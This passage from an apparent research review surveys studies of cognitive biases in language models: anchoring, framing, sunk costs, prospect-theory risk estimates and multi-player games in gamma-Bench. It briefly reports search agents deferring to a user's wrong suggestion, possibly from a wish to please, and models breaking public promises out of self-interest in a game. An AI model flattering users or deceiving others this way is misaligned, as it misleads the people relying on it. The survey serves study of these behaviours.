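The test used 30 pairs of prompts from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Kraishan ran them on seven models from four families and sampled every prompt ten times at each setting, making 12,350 calls in total. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, this was the same model with reasoning switched off, so the weights did not change. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so their counterparts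 were related models with different training.

Kraishan compared the size of the bias scores, ignoring their signs, and found slightly larger scores for the reasoning model in all four families. The pooled difference was +0.031 (p = .157), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074. This estimate is too uncertain to show that reasoning makes bias worse. But even the largest reduction within the interval, 0.010, would be small compared with typical scores of about 0.25 to 0.30.

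The other finding, that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, rests on a narrow range of lengths. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the models actually used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620, and its scores stayed flat. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, but their averages stayed between about 1,300 and 1,600 tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

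Kraishan also tried a simpler remedy for anchoring, which was to instruct the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but only by an average of 0.015, from a score of about 0.16. It fell in five of the seven models and rose in DeepSeek-V3. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

With only five items per bias, that was likely. A sign test calculates how often chance alone would move all the items in the same direction. For five items, that probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so even a perfect result can't reach the usual threshold of .05. More samples from each model would not help, because they would only measure the same five items more precisely. All of Kraishan's results for single biases have this weakness, though the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models uses all 30 items.

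### Studies that found less anchoring

Other researchers have reported that reasoning models resist anchoring better. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions with numerical answers. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, such as whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords. They counted a question as anchored if high and low anchors led to significantly different answers and the gap between the median answers was more than 0.4 times the gap between the anchors. For the other 40, they mentioned an irrelevant number, such as the result on a slot machine, and compared the answers with and without it.

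Qwen3 with reasoning was anchored on 22.0% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25.0%. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was anchored on 27.3%, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 60.5%. The reasoning models did best, but the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o is only about two percentage points. Qwen3 had 30 samples per question while most other models had 100, which makes a significant difference harder to detect. Huang, Bie and colleagues did not test non-reasoning versions of the same models, so size or other training could explain the reasoning models' advantage.

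Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models, including six that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each of the six has an ordinary counterpart of the same size in the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 family. On framing, the reasoning model gave fewer biased answers in all six pairs, by between 2 and 46 percentage points. On anchoring, the reasoning models ranged from 3 points better to 7 points worse, and the average difference was about zero. Knipper and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning helped with framing and had no comparable effect on other biases. The framing result also makes sense given the surgeon question, where writing out the conversion from mortality to success reveals the better option.

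Reasoning can also strengthen a bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates position bias in four small models, with and without written reasoning before the choice. With reasoning, the bias grew in three models. In the fourth, it changed direction and became stronger.

Kraishan's matched comparison is better evidence on anchoring than the ranking by Huang, Bie and colleagues, and Knipper and colleagues' pairs support Kraishan's result. Framing effects may depend on whether the question has a correct answer that a model can work out.

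### The direction of the other biases

Kraishan's signed scores are more surprising than the comparison of reasoning models. Only anchoring had a positive average:

| Bias | Kraishan's average score | Corrected p | Kraishan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 | Present |
| Framing | −0.336 | .010 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 | Opposite in all models, not reliable across items |
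| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 | Opposite in all models, not reliable across items |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | .197 | Opposite in all models, not reliable across items |
| Availability | −0.035 | .256 | Absent |

The framing items describe the same fact positively or negatively, for example as a success rate or a failure rate. People rate the positive version higher. A reversed bias would mean the models prefer the negatively described option. Yet the 20 older models averaged +0.41 on framing in the same benchmark.

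Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutrality. The studies also used different numbers of items and samples. A third possibility is a sign error. Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan's does the reverse. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's values of k as specified. If those values went into the new formula unchanged, shifts in the human direction would come out negative.

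This could happen in the availability test. People give an event a higher probability when they have just heard of an example. Suppose a model does the same and moves from option 4 to option 6. Malberg and colleagues' formula starts from 4 − 6 = −2, so k must be −1 to make the score positive. With the same k, Kraishan's formula gives −1 × (6 − 4)/10 = −0.2, which looks like a reversed bias.

The results fit this explanation well. All five negative biases had positive averages in the original study. Anchoring could have been unaffected, because Malberg and colleagues' formula can also measure how far each answer lies from a reference value such as the anchor. This doesn't prove that there was an error, since Kraishan may have adjusted the signs without saying so. Kraishan has released the scored data and the code, so someone could check, but until then the reversals are doubtful. The problem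 would not affect the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, which ignores signs.

Anchoring itself is well supported. In an early test, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o forecasting questions with a low or a high hint. The answers were higher with the high hint in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. Some hints, such as a share's lowest price in the previous week, were useful evidence, so part of that effect was reasonable. The numbers in Kraishan's anchoring items carry no such information.

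### Biased turns in a conversation

All these tests start with a blank conversation, but real users often explain their own view first. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether this matters. They ran up to 300 scenarios for each of nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark on eight models, mostly from 2024. They ran each test with no earlier message, with a neutral message from the user, and with a user message that showed one of the nine biases. The neutral message separates the effect of having any earlier message from the effect of what the user said.

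A biased message raised the average score in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051. Most of this increase came from having a message at all, biased or not. A neutral message raised the score in seven models, and in five of those the score was significantly lower after a biased message than after a neutral one. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. In GPT-4o, the effect of having a message and the effect of its biased content cancelled out. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.393 with no message, 0.293 after a neutral one and 0.330 after a biased one.

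A user's message that showed one bias, such as anchoring, was no more likely to increase that bias in the models than to increase another. Only the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, rose in all eight models.

Weerasekara and colleagues used Malberg and colleagues' formula but dropped the signs, so a higher score could mean more bias or just less consistent answers. An earlier message might only make a model's choices less stable. Their results still show that a score from a blank conversation may not hold in a longer one.

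### Newer models as search agents

The most recent models in these studies are search agents, which are language models that look up information in several steps before they answer. Xiao and Yu tested ten of them, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026). The researchers invented people, events and documents for the tests so that the models could not answer from memory.

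The anchoring test always put two documents on the first page of search results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and changed only their order. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made models more likely to give that answer, by 26 percentage points for Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model. Xiao and Yu detected an effect in nine of the ten models. The result for the tenth, Anthropic's Fable 5, was uncertain because some responses were missing.

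When the models received all the evidence in full, the effect disappeared in nine of the ten. The order may matter mainly when the evidence is too thin to settle the question, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that searching makes a model more biased. The agents had only three steps, enough to search once and open two documents, which could leave them with one document for each answer. In Xiao and Yu's worked example, the full set had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. The effect is also closer to primacy bias than to the pull of a number on an estimate.

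To test for sunk costs, Xiao and Yu gave the agents a record of ten earlier steps that had made no progress. Compared with an equally long neutral record, this made eight of nine models less likely to change strategy. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven. Whether the record described the work as the model's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. In people, responsibility for the original decision contributes heavily to escalation of commitment, so the agents may just have been continuing the pattern in the record.

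The models differed sharply on the test for confirmation bias, in which a user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 42.0 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 points in Luna, its faster counterpart. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The two OpenAI models found the opposing evidence much less often when the user had suggested an answer. Luna's searches included the suggested name more often, which brought up documents that supported it. Xiao and Yu note that trust in the user, or a wish to please, could produce the same result as confirmation bias.

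"Anchoring" can also mean sticking to an earlier answer. *DERELAB* (2026) measures this with conversations in which new information changes the correct answer. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of cases on one type of reasoning problem and 5% on another. GPT-5-mini did so in about 2%. These tests don't measure how an irrelevant number would affect either model.

### Choices and probabilities in a decision model

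Tests that record only a model's final choice can miss smaller shifts. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. In all 2,000 responses to one sunk-cost test, Jev refused to invest more money. But mentioning an earlier investment raised the probability it gave to investing, from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original version and from 0% to about 9% in a reworded one. This would not affect a program that acts on Jev's choices, but it might affect one that acts on the probabilities.

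Jev showed a small but clear anchoring effect when it recommended a prison sentence for shoplifting after reading the total of two dice. Its average sentence was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9, a difference of 0.30 months. In the study that inspired the test, legal professionals' sentences differed by 2.53 months between the same two totals, about eight times as much.

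Jev did much worse on conjunctions. The probability that someone has a certain job and belongs to an activist group can't exceed the probability that they have the job. People often judge otherwise when the person's description fits an activist. This error is related to representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by resemblance. Jev got the well-known version of the problem right in all 500 responses and a reworded version wrong in all 500. Across 30 such problems, it broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses. Doing well on a famous problem is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the bias.

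### Which biases recent models show

The table covers models released in 2025 and 2026. The percentages from Knipper and colleagues show how often o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave biased answers in tests without a control.

| Bias | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number | Present | Positive in all seven models tested by Kraishan; small in Jev, according to Imperatrice and colleagues |
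| Favouring the first search result | Present in search agents | Detected in nine of ten models by Xiao and Yu, but in only one when they supplied all the evidence |
| Framing as success or failure | Disputed | −0.336 in Kraishan, possibly with the wrong sign; 6% to 26% biased answers in Knipper and colleagues |
| Framing as gains or losses | Disputed | Jev's choices barely changed, but its probabilities moved in opposite directions on two items in Imperatrice and colleagues |
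| Loss aversion | Disputed | −0.586 in Kraishan, but unreliable across items and possibly with the wrong sign |
| Sunk costs and escalation of commitment | Disputed | Dead-end work held back eight of nine agents in Xiao and Yu; small, unreliable negative score in Kraishan; Jev never invested more in Imperatrice and colleagues |
| Confirmation bias | Disputed; differs by model | Large accuracy losses in two OpenAI models and none detected in three Anthropic models in Xiao and Yu |
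| Availability | Absent or weak | −0.035 and unreliable in Kraishan; 2% to 11% biased answers in Knipper and colleagues |
| Representativeness | Present | 28% to 47% biased answers in Knipper and colleagues; Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of responses in Imperatrice and colleagues |
| Overattribution | Present; differs by model | 11% to 46% biased answers in Knipper and colleagues |

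## Measuring how a model treats risk, gains and losses

Two of the disputed verdicts in the previous section, on loss aversion and on framing as gains or losses, concern choices with uncertain results. A person or model that turns down a gamble may be making a mistake or may simply be risk-averse. A useful test has to distinguish risk aversion, which violates no norm, from inconsistency.

### Risk aversion and inconsistency

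The expected value of a gamble is the average amount it would pay if someone played it many times. You calculate it by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of $50.

Expected utility, the third norm in the first section, is the same average taken over u(x) instead of x. If u(x) = √x, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25. So $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. Certainty equivalents are below the expected value for a risk-averse chooser, equal to it for a risk-neutral chooser, and above it for a risk-seeking chooser.

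Expected utility permits all three attitudes, but it requires that a single u(x) could produce all of a model's choices. Suppose a model reliably takes a sure $30 over this gamble when the $30 is listed first, but reliably takes the gamble when the $30 is listed second. No single u(x) could produce both choices, so the model violates expected utility, however cautious or bold it is on average.

### Prospect theory

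Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe the choices people actually make, and estimated its parameters in 1992. The theory treats each outcome x as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, usually the chooser's current position, and gives it the value

v(x) = x^a for gains

v(x) = −L(−x)^a for losses

An exponent a below 1 means each extra dollar matters less than the one before. L measures loss aversion, and an L above 1 gives a loss more weight than an equal gain. The 1992 estimates for people were a = 0.88 and L = 2.25.

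An even chance to win 100 or lose 60 has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = +20. With the 1992 estimates, the gain is worth 100^0.88 = 57.5 and the loss is worth −2.25 × 60^0.88 = −82.6. If both get a weight of 0.5, the gamble is worth about −12.5, so a typical person refuses it. Loss aversion causes the refusal, since someone with the same exponent but an L below about 1.57 would accept the gamble.

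Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The 1992 estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

These weights explain the certainty effect. Kahneman and Tversky gave people a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount, although the gamble had an expected value of 3,200. When they divided both probabilities by four, so that the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

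No utility function allows both majority choices. If u(0) = 0, taking the sure amount implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the same person should also prefer the 25% chance. In prospect theory, the drop from 100% to 80% cuts the weight from 1 to 0.61, while the drop from 25% to 20% only cuts it from 0.29 to 0.26. Losing certainty therefore costs far more than losing the same proportion of a modest chance. (Some instruction-tuned language models show this effect too.)

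The parameters differ in how clearly they indicate a bias. For gains, an exponent below 1 is ordinary risk aversion, whereas a γ other than 1 violates expected utility, as the certainty effect shows. Loss aversion falls in between. Refusing the gamble above is not irrational in itself, but it is irrational to change a choice because the same final outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain.

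### Estimating the parameters from a model's choices

One method is to find a model's certainty equivalent for a gamble, which is the sure amount it values equally. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used gambles such as a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, with seven sure amounts as alternatives. A model that accepts a sure $125.99 but rejects $112.25 has a certainty equivalent between the two. This is below the gamble's expected value of $130, so the model is risk-averse here. The cause could be a low exponent or too little weight on the 30% chance, so researchers use many gambles and look for the parameters that best reproduce all the answers.

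Liu and colleagues took the method from *LLM economicus?* (2024), in which Ross, Kim and Lo ran 56 gambles on nine models, with 100 samples of each. Ross and colleagues first checked whether each model switched consistently from accepting to rejecting, since a model that rejects a sure gain should also reject every smaller one. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed, answering consistently more than 80% of the time. The other seven, including Anthropic's Claude 2.1, were too inconsistent for their risk preferences to be worth estimating.

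GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were less risk-averse than people about gains, and did not distort the probabilities of gains. GPT-4 avoided risk when facing losses, while GPT-4 Turbo sought it, as people tend to. These are differences in preference. But GPT-4 Turbo also distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do, which violates expected utility theory, and it sometimes acted against its own stated strategy. The test may have made both models look more rational than they were, because the prompt that Ross and colleagues print includes the gamble's expected value. A model could compare that number with the sure amounts and ignore the probabilities.

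The role assigned in the prompt can also matter. GPT-4 became less loss-averse when Ross and colleagues told it to act as a teenager or a senior citizen, but Liu and colleagues found no sign that age and gender changed their models' parameters.

Another method uses choices between pairs of gambles. Let D be the prospect-theory value of the safer gamble minus that of the riskier one. A common assumption is that the model chooses the safer gamble with probability

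e^D / (1 + e^D)

The probability of choosing the safer option is 50% when the two options are equally good and approaches 100% as the safer one becomes much better. A program then searches for the values of a, L and γ that make the observed choices most likely.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to seven models, using 35 pairs of gambles from a 2010 economics experiment and sampling each pair 256 times. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were told not to calculate expected values, so the results don't show how those two models would choose if free to calculate them. The last column shows which models met the paper's standards for an acceptable fit.

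| Chooser | Exponent a | Loss aversion L | Acceptable fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 2010 experiment | 0.67 | 2.63 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | Yes |

The exponents are similar, but loss aversion ranges from almost none to well above the human level. The extreme values may be artefacts. Wang and colleagues describe the two estimates of 0.01 as boundary values, meaning the search hit its limit, and GPT-5-mini's estimate of exactly 4.000 looks like another. The low exponents are also open to doubt, because the formula has no separate term for randomness. If a model often contradicts itself, the search has to keep D close to zero, which a low exponent does by shrinking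 the differences between payoffs. Some of the apparent risk aversion could therefore be noise.

### When the estimate fails

The search returns parameters whether or not the model has a stable preference. For example, if a model always picks the first option, the estimate will show extreme risk aversion when the safer gamble comes first in every pair, and extreme risk-seeking when the riskier gamble does. An even mixture of the two orders will make the model look indifferent between all gambles. The order of the options would predict the model's next choice better than any of these estimates.

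Wang and colleagues tested stability by replacing numerical probabilities with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". They first matched each phrase to a number for each model. They offered the model a choice between a prize with a stated probability and the same prize with a probability described by the phrase, and found the stated probability at which it chose each option half the time. They then replaced the probabilities in the original gambles with phrases that roughly matched them. In most models the exponent stayed fairly steady, but loss aversion and probability weighting shifted more.

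Wang and colleagues treat these shifts as inconsistency. However, the phrases matched the original probabilities only approximately, and a phrase leaves more doubt about the odds than a number does. Some people dislike such doubt, and a model might reasonably treat it as an extra risk. Tests that keep the numbers and change only the order or the wording give clearer evidence of inconsistency.

More recent estimates of loss aversion are less erratic. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) gives values of L between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, including 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5-nano. With the human exponent, a model with almost any of these values would accept the gamble of winning 100 or losing 60. The models mostly followed expected value and tended to take the sure option when expected values were equal, which is a permissible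 preference for safety. They rated single gains and losses asymmetrically, but the asymmetry disappeared when they had to choose, so a model's description of a loss is a poor guide to how it will act.

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, argues that models behave as prospect theory predicts, but that the effect depends on the scenario. Payne hypothesises that language carries human judgements about risk, and that models acquire these judgements by learning language. If so, a single L for each model would be misleading, because the same model could be loss-averse in one setting and not in another.

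### Reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people. They started from three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always maximises expected value.

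The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the imaginary chooser. For the leading conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

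A low correlation with expected value doesn't show that a model is irrational, because a consistently risk-averse model would also depart from expected value. Reversing the order of the options gives better evidence, and it often changed the conversational models' choices but hardly ever changed the reasoning models'. So the study shows that the conversational models were inconsistent, while the reasoning models had stable, nearly risk-neutral preferences.

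The result for gains and losses is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues use a formula that scores a model as more consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. Someone who maximises expected value would do so, because the better of two gains becomes the worse of two losses. But someone who dislikes risk in both cases might choose the safer option each time, and would get a low score even though that preference is permissible.

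Ge and colleagues also presented some gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past results instead of stated probabilities. This changed the conversational models' choices a great deal and those of the leading reasoning models much less. Some of this change is reasonable, because 20 results give only a rough idea of the true odds.

Training in mathematics appears to explain much of the difference between the groups. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B chose almost at random between losses, while the mathematical version chose decisively. Expected value is easy to calculate, so this fits the finding by Knipper and colleagues that reasoning helped with framing questions a model could solve by calculation.

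An estimate can depend heavily on the formula used. In the human data, one version of prospect theory gave an exponent of 0.04, which means extreme risk aversion. Another version fitted about equally well but gave 0.87, similar to most of the models. Ge and colleagues think the exponents differ because the first version includes both loss aversion, L, and a parameter for how decisively people choose. When every outcome is a loss, these two appear only as a product, so the data can't separate them, and the fitting procedure may distort the exponent to compensate.

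### How alignment training changes risk attitude

Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, which often means being harmless, helpful and honest. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested whether this training also changes a model's attitude to risk in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on about 60 examples of each quality separately, and on all 180 together. They then asked each model how much of $10 it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it.

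The original model staked $6.98 on average over 100 trials. The version trained for harmlessness staked exactly $5 every time, and the one trained for helpfulness staked $4.98 on average. The version trained on all three qualities staked $1.82. It still staked less than the others when prompted to be risk-loving.

This is a change of preference, not evidence of a bias. The bet's expected profit is zero, so a risk-neutral chooser could stake any amount, and a strictly risk-averse one would stake nothing. The models also read past returns for US shares and government bonds, then divided money between them. When the returns came from recessions, the original model put 43% into shares and the fully trained one put 4%. When they came from other periods, the figures were 54% and 35%.

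The cause of the change is less clear. The combined training set was three times as large as each of the others, so the extra caution could have come from more training rather than from the combination of qualities. The study also didn't include a version fine-tuned on examples unrelated to ethics, which would have shown whether the ethical content mattered.

The 2025 version of the paper, *AI as Decision-Maker*, covers 50 models and five tests of risk attitude. When models split money between shares and bonds, raising the sums a hundredfold barely changed how they ranked by appetite for risk (R² = 0.95). The ranking was less stable in a simple betting task (R² = 0.51). Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on 178 examples of the three qualities. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

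They write that no attitude to risk is right or wrong, but also warn that cautious models could lead firms to invest too little. The new version of the bet shows how both can be true. It offered a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it, for an expected profit of 15.5 cents per dollar. Refusing this bet isn't wrong in itself, but a model that refuses it could still serve a risk-neutral investor badly.

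These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on example answers rather than RLHF, but *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) does include models trained with RLHF. Instruction-tuned models behaved in line with some standard utility functions, while pretrained models and those trained with RLHF departed further from every function tried. This result shows how consistent the models' choices were with those functions, but not how cautious the models were. A poor fit may mean that a model's choices contradict one another, or that its preferences follow some other formula.

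### The same probabilities, worded as gains or losses

The clearest evidence of inconsistency in recent models comes from requests for advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions, split equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one decision, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One version of the prompt gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

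Zhang and colleagues used four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%. Across all models and probabilities, the answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases, and nearly all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In 92% of the changes, wording that mentioned failure moved the answer from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

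| Model | Answers that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

The failure wording also raised the average risk rating in every model, by 0.285 points overall. The increase was largest at a 20% chance of success, where it was 0.535 points, compared with 0.109 at 80%. Human raters who didn't know which wording a model had seen judged that the answers to the failure wording presented the action as riskier and gave more direct guidance.

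Chance explains only a small part of this. In a smaller test with three models and more conversational prompts, two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to different wordings disagreed 34.3%.

A cautious model could consistently answer "no" to all of these questions. "Uncertain" is often sensible too, because many of the prompts leave out the size of the possible gains and losses. The fault is that the answer depends on whether the user mentions the chance of success or the equivalent chance of failure. One could object, as Dentella and colleagues do about frames in general, that a user who mentions failure may be signalling doubt. That might justify a more careful explanation, but it doesn't make the startup a worse investment.

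Kraishan's disputed framing scores, discussed in the previous section, seemed to show that recent models prefer negatively described options, contrary to the human pattern. Zhang and colleagues found the human pattern in all seven of their models, which rated the same action as riskier when the prompt gave its chance of failure. Their questions differed from Kraishan's, so this doesn't prove that Kraishan's scores have the wrong sign, but it makes a general reversal of the human pattern less likely.

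## Decisions in games with several players: gamma-Bench

In the gambles of the previous section, the result depended only on the model's choice and on chance. In a game, it also depends on what other players do, so the model has to predict their actions to choose well. The usual standard for such choices is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

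Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) built gamma-Bench around this standard and describe it in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*. Ten copies of one model play eight games against each other. In six of the games, all players move at once, and they play 20 rounds with feedback after each. A score from 0 to 100 is meant to show how close the copies come to a target strategy, usually the equilibrium.

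The benchmark tests strategic ability, so a low score is not in itself evidence of a cognitive bias. A model may score low because it miscalculates, misunderstands the rules or prefers to cooperate. In some games, a flawed scoring rule also lowers scores.

| Game | Rules | Target strategy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 2/3 of the average | Choose a whole number from 0 to 100; the closest to two-thirds of the average wins | Choose 0 | 100 minus the average choice |
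| El Farol Bar | Going pays 10 if at most 60% go and 0 if more do; staying home pays 5 | Go with a probability of 60% | Falls as the share who go moves away from 60% |
| Divide the dollar | Bid for part of 100 coins; all receive their bids if the total is 100 or less, and nothing otherwise | Bid 10 | 100 minus the gap between the total and 100 |
| Public goods game | Keep or contribute 20 tokens; the pot doubles and all ten players share it equally | Contribute nothing | Percentage of tokens kept |
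| Diner's dilemma | Order a cheap or a costly dish; all split the bill | Order the costly dish | Percentage of costly orders |
| First-price auction | The highest bidder wins and pays that bid | Bid less than the item is worth to you | Average percentage by which bids fall below that worth |
| Battle royale | Take turns shooting until one player is left | Aim at the opponent with the best hit rate | Percentage of shots aimed at that opponent |
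| Pirate game | The most senior pirate proposes a split of 100 coins and goes overboard if the others vote it down | Keep 96 coins and give one each to four others | Half for proposals near the target, half for correct votes |

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

If the other players choose at random, their average will be about 50, and the winning number will be about 33. If everyone works this out and chooses 33, the winning number falls to 22. Each further step of this reasoning lowers it again, until everyone chooses 0 and nobody can do better by changing.

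People usually stop after one or two steps, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). In experiments with 15 to 18 people each, which Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average guess was 36.73. Ariel Rubinstein later found an average of 36.2 among 2,423 people. GPT-3.5 averaged 34.59 in gamma-Bench, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's play is closer to human behaviour than to the equilibrium.

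The resemblance between GPT-3.5's guesses and people's is superficial. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, people's guesses fell to an average of 27.05, but GPT-3.5 still averaged 34.59 under that rule. The figures also measure different things, because Nagel's come from people's first guesses and GPT-3.5's is an average over 20 rounds. In the first round, GPT-3.5 chose numbers around 50, which is where the reasoning starts, and it chose lower numbers only after seeing the results.

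An even simpler version sets the ratio to 0, so the winning number is 0 whatever anyone else does and players don't have to predict anything. GPT-3.5 still averaged about 21, while GPT-4o averaged less than 1. But GPT-4o had trouble when the ratio was above 1. With a ratio of 4/3, the same reasoning leads upwards from 50 to 67, then 89, then the maximum of 100. GPT-4o averaged 46, while people in Nagel's experiment averaged 60. GPT-4o may have learned from descriptions of the famous version that low numbers win.

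A model that scores 100 in this game could still lose to people. Against people who average 37, the winning number is about 25, and a player who chooses 0 will often lose to someone who thought less far ahead. Teo cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which newer models guessed around 18, between the human average and the equilibrium. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests more directly whether models can beat people, by having them play against records of real people's guesses.

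### Cooperation in the diner's dilemma

In the diner's dilemma, ten diners split the bill equally. The costly dish is worth 20 to a diner and costs 20, and the cheap dish is worth 15 and costs 10. If all ten order the cheap dish, each is left with 15 − 10 = 5. If one switches to the costly dish, the bill rises from 100 to 110, and that diner is left with 20 − 11 = 9. Whatever the others order, switching adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1 to their share of the bill. But if everyone switches, each diner is left with 20 − 20 = 0.

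This last outcome is the equilibrium and scores 100, while the outcome that is better for everyone scores 0. GPT-3.5 mostly ordered the cheap dish and scored 4.0 in the main run. In the first version of the paper, *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), cooperation was the target, and the same run scored 96.0. The scoring changed in April 2024 to favour "rational strategies (being self-interested)", according to the update log on the project's page, CUHK-ARISE's *GAMA-Bench* (2023).

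The change altered which prompt scored best. Adding "Let's think step by step" made GPT-3.5 order the costly dish far more often. In 2024, Huang and colleagues counted this as harm to the group and found that telling the model to act as a cooperative assistant worked best. In the published version, step-by-step prompting scored best, raising GPT-3.5's overall score from 45.9 to 57.9. Almost 10 of those 12 points come from the diner's dilemma, where the score rose from 4.0 to 82.5. The other seven games add about 2 points in total, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

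Self-interest is a defensible target here. The players know when the game will end, so a selfish diner has no reason to hold back in the last round. If everyone will order the costly dish then anyway, holding back in the round before gains nothing either, and so on back to the first. However, the prompt doesn't clearly call for selfish play. It sets the goal of maximising overall satisfaction, "balancing the quality of the dish and the cost shared", which a model could take as a request to keep the bill down. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses the same game with different payoffs and tells each player to maximise its own payout. It finds that frontier models given such instructions easily break public promises out of self-interest.

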